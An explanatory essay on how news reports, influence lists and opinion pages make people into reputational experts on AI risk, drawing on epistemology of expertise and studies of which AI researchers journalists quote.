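# How news, influence lists, opinion pages and podcasts make experts on AI risk

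## What does it mean for the media to make someone an expert on AI risk?

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from unfair parole decisions to AI catastrophe, which is harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Most of the public never reads their papers and instead learns about the dispute from news stories, magazine lists of influential people, opinion columns and long podcasts. In each case a gatekeeper, meaning an editor, reporter, producer or host, decides whom to feature. By featuring someone, the gatekeeper passes on that person's views and also tells the audience that the person is worth hearing.

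The choice also matters outside the press. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organisation, collected signatures from AI experts and public figures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September, the president of the European Commission echoed the statement in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

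Much of the public argument is about p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing such a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, the programs, trained on examples, that underlie today's AI. By December 2024 he had put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Open Magazine's *Who Is Geoffrey Hinton?*. His estimate specifies an outcome and a time frame, but many do not. A bare "20 per cent" could refer to extinction or to a loss of control that everyone survives, by 2050 or at any time, with or without new laws. Comparing two people's numbers therefore may not show whether they disagree.

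The number also doesn't show how firmly Hinton holds it. In an interview he gave the same month, published as the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he called it crazy to say that all will be fine and equally crazy to say that AI will inevitably take over. "We really don't know," he added. His estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is compatible with that remark, since it is one way to express uncertainty as a number, but a reader who sees only the figure may mistake it for a measurement.

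### Being an expert and being taken for one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguished objective experts from reputational experts. An objective expert has more true beliefs about a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because someone could meet that standard just by knowing more than an ignorant public, Goldman also requires the expert to hold a substantial body of truths and have the skill to work out true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an objective expert, whether or not the belief is correct.

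On neural networks, Hinton is both. The University of Toronto records that he received the Association for Computing Machinery's Turing Award for 2018 with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and that he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that make machine learning with neural networks possible. A newspaper is right to present him as an authority on how these networks learn.

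British media quoted Barbara Santini dozens of times as a psychiatrist. She supposedly worked for a website that sells sex toys, but she does not exist. *Named*, an investigation for the trade publication Press Gazette (Waugh, 2026), lists more than 50 apparently invented experts who had featured over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. The firms behind them wanted links from news sites, which raise a company's place in search results. The case does not concern AI risk, and well-known AI researchers, unlike Santini, are real. It is useful here because her standing as an expert came entirely from publication.

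The media can certainly make someone an expert by reputation, but philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to anything more. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argued in 2025 that a person has expert authority only if the public appraises them as an expert. On that view, media coverage would help create real expert authority. Watson (2025) rejects the argument and defends objective accounts of authority. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, points out that a purely social view of expertise has trouble with frauds, and Santini is an example of this problem. It seems better to say that public recognition gives people influence, and to leave open whether they know the subject.

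Goldman's strict definition is hard to apply to AI risk. If two researchers hold opposite views on whether advanced AI will escape human control, at least one of them is wrong about the main question, and nobody can yet say which. Goldman allows for this with a weaker sense of "expert", in which an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly, and knows how prominent people in the field have responded to them, even if his or her own answer turns out to be false. This weaker sense is about the only one anybody can apply to AI catastrophe today.

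### Which kind of knowledge?

Suppose a guest on a news programme says that there is a 15 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2050, and that governments should therefore halt the training of larger models. This claim draws on at least five kinds of expertise. People who build models can judge what present systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Safety researchers study whether training can leave a system with goals its makers never intended, and whether tests would reveal them. Forecasters estimate probabilities like the 15 per cent figure, and their skill lies in calibration, which means that about 15 in 100 of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 15 per cent chance should happen. Policy specialists consider whether a halt would hold and who would enforce it. Philosophers ask whether a small chance of extinction outweighs large and likelier benefits.

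Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls questions of this sort "hybridized" because they require evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, a question to which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all contribute. Epistemic trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, and his fame helped the claim spread widely before medical trials failed to support it. Ballantyne thinks people may look into whatever they like, but he faults them for holding confident opinions on matters they are not equipped to judge.

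Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is easier to check than a prediction of extinction. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto that year, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune, he said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, remembers that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that the other two AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not push back. All three researchers knew how machines learn to classify images, but none of them read scans for a living.

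Ten years later, the average American radiologist earns more than half a million dollars. Eight years after the speech, a young doctor wrote in The New Republic that the shortage of radiologists was the largest in history, and that he or she knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. It would be unfair to call the whole episode trespassing, because Hinton's forecast that neural networks would become good at reading medical images came from within his own field and was a decent one. Gans rightly treats the advice to stop training radiologists as a separate claim. That advice required knowledge of what else radiologists do all day and how hospitals adopt new tools, but Hinton's standing in neural networks lent it weight.

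Hinton conceded part of this in 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed a rule that fits this case almost exactly. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) reports the rule as saying that experts should add a qualification when they speak outside their field and listeners are likely to take their words as expert testimony.

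People who defend a trespasser usually say that skills transfer, and sometimes they do. Ballantyne describes an experiment, first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target that appeared out of place because light bends at the surface. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had heard an explanation of refraction needed fewer shots than the others, because the same principle governed the new task. In the argument about AI catastrophe, knowledge of how training shapes a network plausibly carries over to the question of unintended goals, but it helps far less with how governments will react. Hinton argued in the Nobel interview that less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones (the one good example he knows of is a baby controlling its mother). A biologist or a philosopher is as well placed as he is to assess that analogy.

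In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith raises a serious objection to all this policing when he asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The objection is strong for AI risk, because engineers could claim the subject and dismiss the philosophers, or safety researchers could dismiss the engineers, and each group would have a reason. Ballantyne's remedies are to acquire the missing competence or to answer only the narrower questions that fall within one's own. The second would leave almost nobody to answer the question the public is asking. A more modest demand is that speakers and reporters make clear which kind of knowledge each part of a claim rests on.

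### Why reputation has so much room

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best. Ordinary people cannot predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens, so an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned their trust.

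Experience offers almost no way to test forecasts of AI catastrophe. There are no earlier cases to learn from, and Hinton says humanity has never before made something more intelligent than itself. An estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance within 30 years can't be settled until around 2054, and even then survival would not refute it, because survival was the more likely outcome under the forecast. Forecasts about what AI will be able to do can be checked much sooner, so they are more useful as a test. In the Nobel interview, Hinton gave even odds of AI smarter than humans within roughly four to 19 years. But a person could be right about when AI will surpass humans and wrong about the consequences.

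Credentials are not much more help. Radiologists need a licence, but no licence or degree defines the field of AI risk, and a doctorate in machine learning certifies only skill in machine learning. Publications don't identify experts very well either. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries without peer review dominated the debate. They then examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold and poorly supported claims there too. They are critics of the whole line of thought about existential risk from AI, and a search for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI" will miss technical safety work that uses other words. Still, their finding makes it hard to treat journal publication as a substitute for a licence.

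Bias is easier for an outsider to look into. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. Leaving removes one reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't add to what he knows. A listener who cannot follow the technical steps of an argument may fall back on how quickly and smoothly the speaker answers. Goldman accepts that fluency can be a sign of mastery, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* goes further, arguing that laypeople cannot solve the problem with criteria like Goldman's, because applying them in the way required would take genuine expertise.

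### From selection to standing

So the audience relies on the gatekeeper, who has similar difficulties and must also meet a deadline. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time brings together research on how reporters pick their sources, nearly all of it about subjects other than AI. Reporters look for people who are knowledgeable, available at short notice, good at communicating and willing to state a clear opinion. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already used the same person.

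Reporters then give the person a label. They have only a few words to explain why anyone should listen, and "AI expert" does so without specifying which of the five competences the person has. "Godfather of AI" is more vivid but no more exact. It honours Hinton's part in building the technology, and the narrower "godfather of deep learning" names the right field, though the University of Toronto noted that he told the Daily Telegraph he felt "slightly embarrassed" by it. Headlines then use the title to introduce claims of another kind. CBS News used it in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* in 2023, and it appeared again in November 2026 in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy's (2026) interview with him for Channel 4 News. The label encourages readers to treat his real achievement as authority for a forecast of disaster.

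After that, other people ask the expert for advice. On September 16, 2026, Hinton addressed a briefing on AI for senators at the US Capitol. Ten days later, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), a Fortune article illustrated with a photograph from that day, reported his account of how AI might come to want to get rid of people. Time, following the media scholar Matt Carlson, calls this pattern mutual legitimation: the source gains authority from appearing in the news, and the news outlet gains authority from having such a source. Nobody can say how much of Hinton's invitation was due to the press and how much to his Nobel Prize. For someone without the prize, press coverage may be most of the evidence a senator's staff has.

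How much should a long list of appearances count? Goldman has a piece of probability theory that fits, although he wrote it about experts who agree with one another and not about editors. Let H be the claim that a certain person really is an expert on AI risk, and let X and Y be two editors who each present the person as one. The weight that their combined choice lends to H is a product of two ratios:

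P(X chooses | H) / P(X chooses | not H) × P(Y chooses | X chose, H) / P(Y chooses | X chose, not H)

If Y simply follows X, Y is just as likely to choose the person whether H is true or false. The second ratio therefore equals one, and the second appearance adds no evidence, nor does the twentieth. Repeated appearances count as evidence only to the extent that later editors would have caught a mistake the first editor made, for instance by asking specialists who had no part in the original story.

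There are two simple views of what determines media visibility, meaning how often and how prominently a person appears. One is that gatekeepers want people who know the subject and mostly find them. A study of German COVID-19 reporting, described by Time, supports this view for the pandemic, since journalists tended to choose scientists with high expertise in the crisis. The other view is that the people we hear most are those who are quick, vivid, confident and willing to talk to journalists. Earlier research, according to the same study, often found a rather poor match between scientific expertise and media appearances. It is hard to tell which view is right by watching television, because someone who has thought about a problem for decades will often speak fluently about it too. Testing the two views requires cases where knowledge and performance differ, such as a well-informed researcher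 who is dull on air, and a measure of knowledge that doesn't depend on reputation.

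## Whom do journalists quote about AI, and why are they so often the same people?

Citations give a rough measure of expertise that is largely independent of press coverage, because researchers cite a paper when they have used it or want to dispute it. In 2019 the communication scholar J. Scott Brennen and three colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism compared citations with news appearances for 300 AI academics. Their factsheet, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general rather than AI catastrophe. But it compares scholarly standing with media visibility, while later studies of AI coverage have mostly measured only visibility.

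The team searched Google Scholar for people with university email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as their speciality. They selected the 150 most cited in the UK and the same number in the US. Then they counted how often each name appeared together with AI keywords in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. A mention could be a quotation or a reference to the person.

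The most cited people were mostly not the ones in the news:

| Group of scholars | Share of news mentions (UK / US) | Share of citations (UK / US) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned | 76.9% / 70% | 9.1% / 7.9% |
| Ten most cited | 7.5% / 3.6% | 27.4% / 20.2% |
| With an industry affiliation (20 / 29 people) | 56.6% / 71.9% | 15% / 19.3% |
| Never mentioned (61.7% / 56% of scholars) | 0 / 0 | 54.7% / 52.1% |

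Across both countries only 12 people had more than 30 mentions each. Together they had 64.1 per cent of the mentions and 5.9 per cent of the citations, which leaves 35.9 per cent of the mentions and 94.1 per cent of the citations for the other 288. Mentions per citation, for the twelve compared with the rest, come to:

(64.1 / 5.9) ÷ (35.9 / 94.1) ≈ 10.86 ÷ 0.3815 ≈ 28

So the twelve received about 28 times as many mentions per citation as everyone else. This comparison is a little unfair to them because the team singled them out for their mentions, and any group chosen that way will look over-mentioned. Also, two of the twelve are philosophers, who generally collect fewer citations than computer scientists.

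The regression is a better guide because it uses the whole sample. It relates mentions to citations, field, length of career, gender and industry affiliation, such as a second post at a technology company. The Reuters Institute researchers found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions. Industry affiliation was the strongest predictor. The researchers estimated that, other factors being equal, affiliated scholars received 34.6 times as many mentions as unaffiliated ones in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US. They warn that these estimates are very uncertain, and the simple averages show a much smaller gap. In the UK, 20 affiliated scholars received 56.6 per cent of the mentions and the other 130 received the rest, so affiliated scholars averaged about eight times as many mentions each. In the US, they averaged about eleven times as many.

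Women made up 18 of the 300, or 6 per cent. They received 6.7 per cent of the mentions and 4.2 per cent of the citations, so overall the press reproduced the field's imbalance without making it worse. But the eight American women received 11.4 per cent of the American mentions, while the ten British women received only 1.4 per cent of the British ones. In the American model, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions, though one or two famous names could produce that result in such a small group.

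The study found no link between citations and mentions, but everyone in its sample was already among the most cited people in the field. A factor that matters across a whole profession can have little visible effect among its top members. Height, for example, helps people become professional basketball players, but it's a poor guide to which professionals score most. Reporters may well prefer eminent researchers to obscure ones and then choose among the eminent on other grounds. Citations also don't measure knowledge of AI risk. A researcher can collect thousands of them for an image-recognition method without ever having thought about whether AI might escape human control. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that the AI academics the public hears most are the ones other academics rely on most.

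### What makes a reporter call the same number again

The team also interviewed British technology journalists and AI researchers, who spoke largely about the practical demands of reporting. A new source takes time to find and may turn out to be slow or incomprehensible, while someone who gave a usable quotation last month will probably do so again. Two journalists described returning to familiar sources, though neither suggested that those sources knew the most. One said that when reporters, especially in broadcasting, find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, they stick with that person "for maybe too long". The other, whose outlet had begun to track the gender of its sources, said that "you always end up going back to certain people".

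Some reporters at tabloids and online-only outlets also had traffic targets. Combined with deadlines, these targets push reporters towards topics that have drawn readers before.

Technology companies make it easier for journalists to choose familiar names, because they can afford large press offices. One reporter estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Many universities cannot match this effort, which may explain part of the industry effect. But companies also like to hire researchers who are already prominent, so in some cases the fame may have led to the job. A British journalist complained that every academic in the field "ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The data cannot separate the two explanations, and each is probably true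 in some cases.

Reporters also look to other outlets for story ideas and sources, partly to avoid missing anything important, and some admitted to reusing quotations from articles or press releases. A tabloid technology reporter called this "basically bridging the line with stealing". One interview can so produce several appearances without anyone contacting the researcher again. By Goldman's calculation, these repeats make the researcher more visible but add no evidence of expertise.

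These habits compound. Suppose two researchers are equally knowledgeable, but a reporter happens to call one of them first and the conversation goes well. The next reporter finds that researcher's name in the archive and quotes them again, which makes the name easier for later reporters to find. After some years, one researcher could have dozens of mentions and the other none, although no editor ever compared them. Brennen's team found roughly this distribution, with a dozen heavily used names and a majority whom the press never mentioned. Skill at dealing with the press would produce a similar distribution, so the figures alone don't show how much luck was involved.

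Researchers differ in how much they want to talk to journalists. Michael Wooldridge, a researcher in the sample who had headed Oxford's computer science department, told the team that part of his job was now "to be a commentator on what's going on in AI". Kate Devlin of King's College London wanted to correct myths about the technology. Earlier research suggests that other scientists hesitate to talk to journalists, and a reporter two hours from deadline will not spend that time trying to persuade them.

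Journalists covering bioethics also relied heavily on one expert, long before the current debate about AI. *Dr. Soundbite* (Kruvand, 2012) examined how the American bioethicist Arthur Caplan came to be quoted so often in science and medical stories. For two decades he was in effect the whole field's representative in the press. He understood how newsrooms work, gave pithy quotations and believed in engaging with the public. His critics worried that people would mistake his opinions for *the* ethical position.

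Caplan was an extreme case of a general pattern. Four years earlier, in *Bioethicists in the News*, Kruvand had analysed 456 stories published in six American newspapers between 1992 and 2006 and interviewed a science or medical reporter at each paper. The vast majority of the stories quoted only one bioethicist, although people in the field vary widely in religion, training and outlook. A handful had become habitual sources. The bioethicists tended to supply opinions rather than facts, and were much more likely to criticise than to advocate. They also mostly responded to stories already in the news, whereas a technology company's press office tries to generate new ones.

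Kruvand's evidence comes from stories about subjects such as stem cells, cloning and the end of life, but the worry about Caplan applies to any subject on which specialists disagree, including AI catastrophe. If a story quotes only one expert, the reader learns what that person thinks but can't tell that an equally qualified colleague would have said the opposite.

### Company people and "outside experts"

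Industry was prominent among all AI sources, not only academic ones. In 2018 Brennen and two of the same colleagues studied eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets for the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nielsen, one of those colleagues, later wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and that 33 per cent of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia.

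Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, sampled New York Times articles from January to March 2024. The articles drew 67 per cent of the people they quoted from the commercial technology industry. The remaining third came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Industry people also made up 61 per cent of everyone the articles mentioned, compared with about 3.5 per cent from civil society organisations.

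Barakat also examined how the paper labeled its sources. For expertise on what a technology could do, the paper usually turned to someone from a company, and some articles called these people "AI experts" without qualification. Another article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert", though the paper did not call company people "inside experts". It also tended to present people from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they actually said. One article reported a warning about regulation from "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them.

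The paper's habit is partly justified. An engineer who built a model is well placed to describe its abilities, and in that sense a Berkeley professor without access to it is an outsider. But the same unqualified label is a problem when it covers statements about jobs, elections or the chance of AI catastrophe, because the engineer has no inside knowledge of those questions.

The 67 per cent figure also needs care, because Barakat does not give the number of articles and the figure covers only one newspaper over three months. Reporters also don't always quote people as experts. If a company is being sued, a competent reporter will quote its chief executive, and nobody will take the answer for neutral expertise. It would be more informative to count people who speak about their own firm separately from people whom a reporter asks to explain AI.

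The Canadian press relied on its own small circle, in which the famous names were scientists. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues counted names in 7,244 articles on AI from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, appeared 491 times in 344 articles, and Hinton appeared 190 times in 117. No researcher from the critical study of AI appeared more than 40 times. The only critic mentioned regularly was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, fewer than the Terminator's 79. Yves Gingras, a Montreal historian of science and technology, had eight.

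Bengio was named in 344 articles, less than 5 per cent of the total. That was still far more than any other scientist, and most of the people named more often were politicians or technology bosses such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

The Canadian team interviewed 14 journalists, who gave reasons for their choice of sources that had as much to do with respect as with convenience. One asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than the person designing it. A freelancer said that even a reporter who is very good at mathematics finds it hard to stay critical when facing Bengio, who explains things well and knows far more. Nearly 45 per cent of the French-language articles ran in the business pages, where reporters are less likely to look for a sociologist to quote.

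Dandurand and colleagues object that these scientists had interests of their own. Bengio had co-founded an AI company, Element AI, and Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto. They add that the scientists seldom kept to their own field. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Bengio toured the media to promote a contact-tracing app from Mila, the institute he directed. He told the Montreal Gazette that political leaders would have to persuade people to use it, as they had persuaded them to wear masks. This is a claim about public behaviour, and a career in neural networks gives nobody special knowledge of that, though he may well have been right.

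In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) directly measured whether the choice of sources in an article goes together with its tone. Trained coders read 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. They judged whether each article dwelt more on the benefits of AI or on its costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product under discussion. University researchers describing their own systems counted as having a stake, which seems right, since a reputation can depend on a project as much as a salary can.

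Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 71 per cent focused mainly on benefits. The share was 46 per cent among articles that also cited other sources, and 12 per cent among those that cited nobody with a stake, including those that cited nobody at all. Seven of the eight articles that cited an activist focused mainly on downsides, as did 63 per cent of those that cited a politician or government source.

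This gradient is steep, but it does not prove that sources set the tone. The kind of story may determine both, since a reporter covering a product launch will ring the manufacturer and a reporter investigating biased software will ring its critics. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. They did this in 38 per cent of such articles in the New York Times and 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal, which suggests that the newspaper matters as well as the sources.

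### Who speaks about extinction

Very little of this coverage concerned AI catastrophe. Vicsek and colleagues found only a few articles that mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" rarely appeared. The subject became common after ChatGPT was released, and many of the people who raised it were already in reporters' contact lists.

Bengio is the clearest example. The Canadian research, whose counts stop in 2021, describes him and Hinton as advocates of AI with an interest in its success. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, complained that reports on the letter relied on "alarmist tropes" and overshadowed documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. Ten years of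 coverage had established Bengio as the man to ask about AI, and he kept that standing when his message changed.

Horváthová's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025), examines who speaks in such stories. She searched British newspapers for the six months after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. Of the 423 articles she found, 196, from 33 newspapers, mentioned AI as a threat to humanity's existence, most of them only in passing. She chose five for close analysis.

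Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton appeared repeatedly in those five. All the sources were men from the global north, and few came from outside computer science, the AI industry or government. Most of the articles treated company leaders and academics as more or less a single group of "experts". The Independent's 439-word report on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, for example, drew on Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Three of the four worked for large AI companies, and the other had just left one.

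The articles also gave little space to how AI might kill everyone. They typically quoted a warning from an influential person and then moved on to another subject, such as disinformation or, in a Scottish paper, the prospects of the local life sciences industry. Readers who wanted to assess the danger had almost nothing to go on except the standing of the person quoted. This seems more important than which people were quoted, because readers can test an argument even if its source is badly chosen, whereas a bare warning is only as good as the judgment of the person who gave it.

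Five articles are too few to show how often anyone is quoted in the British press, and Horváthová picked them for variety, not at random. Two were opinion pieces, one by a novelist and one by a pair of Oxford professors, and columnists don't look for sources the way reporters do. She also says that she opposes talk of distant apocalypse and that she took up the topic because she had noticed how much the news media focused on it. Her dissertation is a useful description of how a warning enters a news story. Surveys of the field are needed to judge how well the usual names represent researchers in general.

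### Hype, gloom or both?

These studies disagree about whether the press hypes AI. Nielsen's review of the research concludes that coverage tends to follow industry and often takes claims about the technology at face value. He cites an analysis of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive about AI and emphasized economics. One of the Canadian journalists said the press presents new technologies in a very "wow" way 90 per cent of the time. Daily Maverick's *Hype and Western values are shaping AI reporting in Africa* (2025) makes the same criticism of African coverage.

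Vicsek and colleagues found something close to the opposite in their three American dailies. Few articles made grandiose promises, and those that did usually kept them to a sentence or two linked to somebody from industry. More articles dwelt on disappointments, such as the failure of IBM's Watson system to perform as promised. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found no systematic hype either, but they did find a steady assumption that AI is coming whether people want it or not. Magalhães argues that this still serves the large technology companies.

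The two descriptions conflict partly because they cover different places and dates, and both can be accurate. The Canadian newspapers were covering a national industry that had received more than a billion dollars of public money, often in their business pages. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year when American interest in AI had dropped from its 2019 peak.

Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "hype" means. Vicsek and colleagues reserve the word for extravagant optimism at a time of growing attention, so a forecast of human extinction would not qualify. Dandurand and colleagues object to both alarming and rosy forecasts, largely because both draw attention to what AI might become and away from what it does now. Nielsen mentions the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the extinction stories an "AI panic". If "hype" also covers alarming forecasts, a newspaper that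 took two-thirds of its quotations from industry and badly frightened its readers would be hyping AI in both respects. Heavy reliance on industry therefore doesn't show that coverage is optimistic, especially since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction warning.

For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 English-language articles from January 2022 to September 2024, about 8,900 of them centrally about AI, and had two language models identify the moral of each story and judge its tone. North American papers stressed risk, greed and skepticism more than papers in China, India and the Middle East did. But the North American coverage of AI was, if anything, slightly less negative than the coverage of other subjects. The estimated chance that a North American article was negative was 33.1 per cent if it was about AI and 40.8 per cent if it was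 about something else.

The articles about "something else" in that comparison came from the same keyword search, so they are not a fair sample of all news. Piper and Pearman also report that North America's lead in cautionary morals shrinks from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 when they adjust for negative tone. But a cautionary moral usually gives a story a negative tone, so the adjustment removes part of what it is supposed to explain. Even so, American papers that run frightening stories about AI also run frightening stories about many other subjects.

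All these figures describe coverage from before October 2024, and the competition for reporters' attention has become more open since then. In December 2025, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that money from critics of AI was supporting journalism on the subject, while OpenAI and its allies seemed to be taking a more aggressive line with the press. Counting quotations would miss the influence of such funding, because a grant can affect which stories a newsroom has the staff to pursue without the donor's name appearing in any of them.

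## How do opinion pieces, resignations and viral posts turn their authors into authorities?

A reporter who quotes an AI researcher picks a sentence or two, sets them beside other material and can call someone who disagrees. An opinion editor chooses an article for its claim and gives its author the whole space, usually with no opposing view. Any objection appears on another day, from another contributor, and many readers of the first article never see it. The article runs under the outlet's name, with a short note on why the author is worth reading.

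Opinion pieces have an advantage over news reports because their authors have room to explain their reasoning. Horváthová found that British news stories repeated warnings of extinction with almost none of the reasoning behind them. A careful reader of an opinion piece can check the reasoning for mistakes, but has to find them without help.

TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on March 29, 2023. The open letter that Bengio signed, which called for a six-month pause, appeared the same day. Yudkowsky declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and he argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

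TIME's note described him as a decision theorist who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley, California. It said he had worked since 2001 on aligning advanced AI, which means making it pursue the goals its makers intend, and that he "is widely regarded as a founder of the field". In Goldman's terms, that last phrase certifies a reputation. He does have that reputation, but it is for work on alignment, and in the essay he also made claims about how governments should weigh the danger of nuclear war.

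Two days later, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at the White House press briefing. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reports that Doocy cited an unnamed "expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" who said that unless there was an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and others in the room chuckled, and she remarked on Doocy's delivery. She then said that the White House had seen the letter from the institute and had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October. The letter in the news that week came from a different organization, the Future of Life Institute, and Yudkowsky had refused to sign it.

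Doocy had also shortened the quotation. In the passage printed in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Yudkowsky writes that he and "many researchers" expect everyone to die as the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions. Doocy left out "most likely" and the other researchers. That did not grossly distort the essay, which goes on to call the outcome obvious. Leaving out the argument mattered more, because the briefing room heard only that an expert at an institute had made a prediction, and Jean-Pierre could deal with that in a few sentences.

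Later that year, in an article about its first list of influential people in AI, TIME recalled that the essay had "prompted discussion in the White House press briefing room". It didn't mention the laughter. It now called Yudkowsky an "AI safety advocate", which is fair but differs from "founder of the field". TIME had chosen to publish Yudkowsky, a reporter had cited him because TIME published him, and TIME then took credit for the citation.

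In the same spring the Financial Times ran "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. He wrote that such a system could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Hogarth said his essay was the most read story on the newspaper's website that day. Steve Rose, a Guardian writer, reported that an article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. These figures come from the writers and concern single articles. They measure how many people opened a page, not the author's expertise, but they give editors who see them a reason to commission similar articles.

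Freethink is hostile to such warnings and wants journalists to ask who is issuing them, which ideas shaped them and who pays for the work. An author's note would be a natural place for the answers. Asher's news report mentioned that the investor Peter Thiel and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin had supported Yudkowsky's institute in the past, but TIME's note did not. Knowing about donors helps a reader judge bias, though it can't show that an argument is wrong.

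### Who writes about long-term risk

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers. They found 318 pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, of which only 74 were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided these among themselves, with the authors' names removed, and judged whether each piece's core argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence), a concrete short-term risk, or no risk.

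Eleven pieces dealt with long-term risk, 31 with short-term risk and 32 with no risk. Academics wrote eight of the eleven, academics and industry people together wrote two, and someone from industry wrote one. The academics who warned of long-term risk were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers. Computer science was the most common discipline among the academic authors, but none of its 15 entries concerned long-term risk. Thirteen concerned short-term risk and two concerned no risk. All four long-term entries under mathematics belonged to one person, who therefore wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven pieces.

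The numbers are small and slightly less reliable than they look. The long-term entries by discipline add up to 14 for 11 pieces, presumably because the researchers counted co-authors separately. A few jointly signed articles could therefore account for many of the 13 computer scientists. The coders also divided the texts among themselves, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed.

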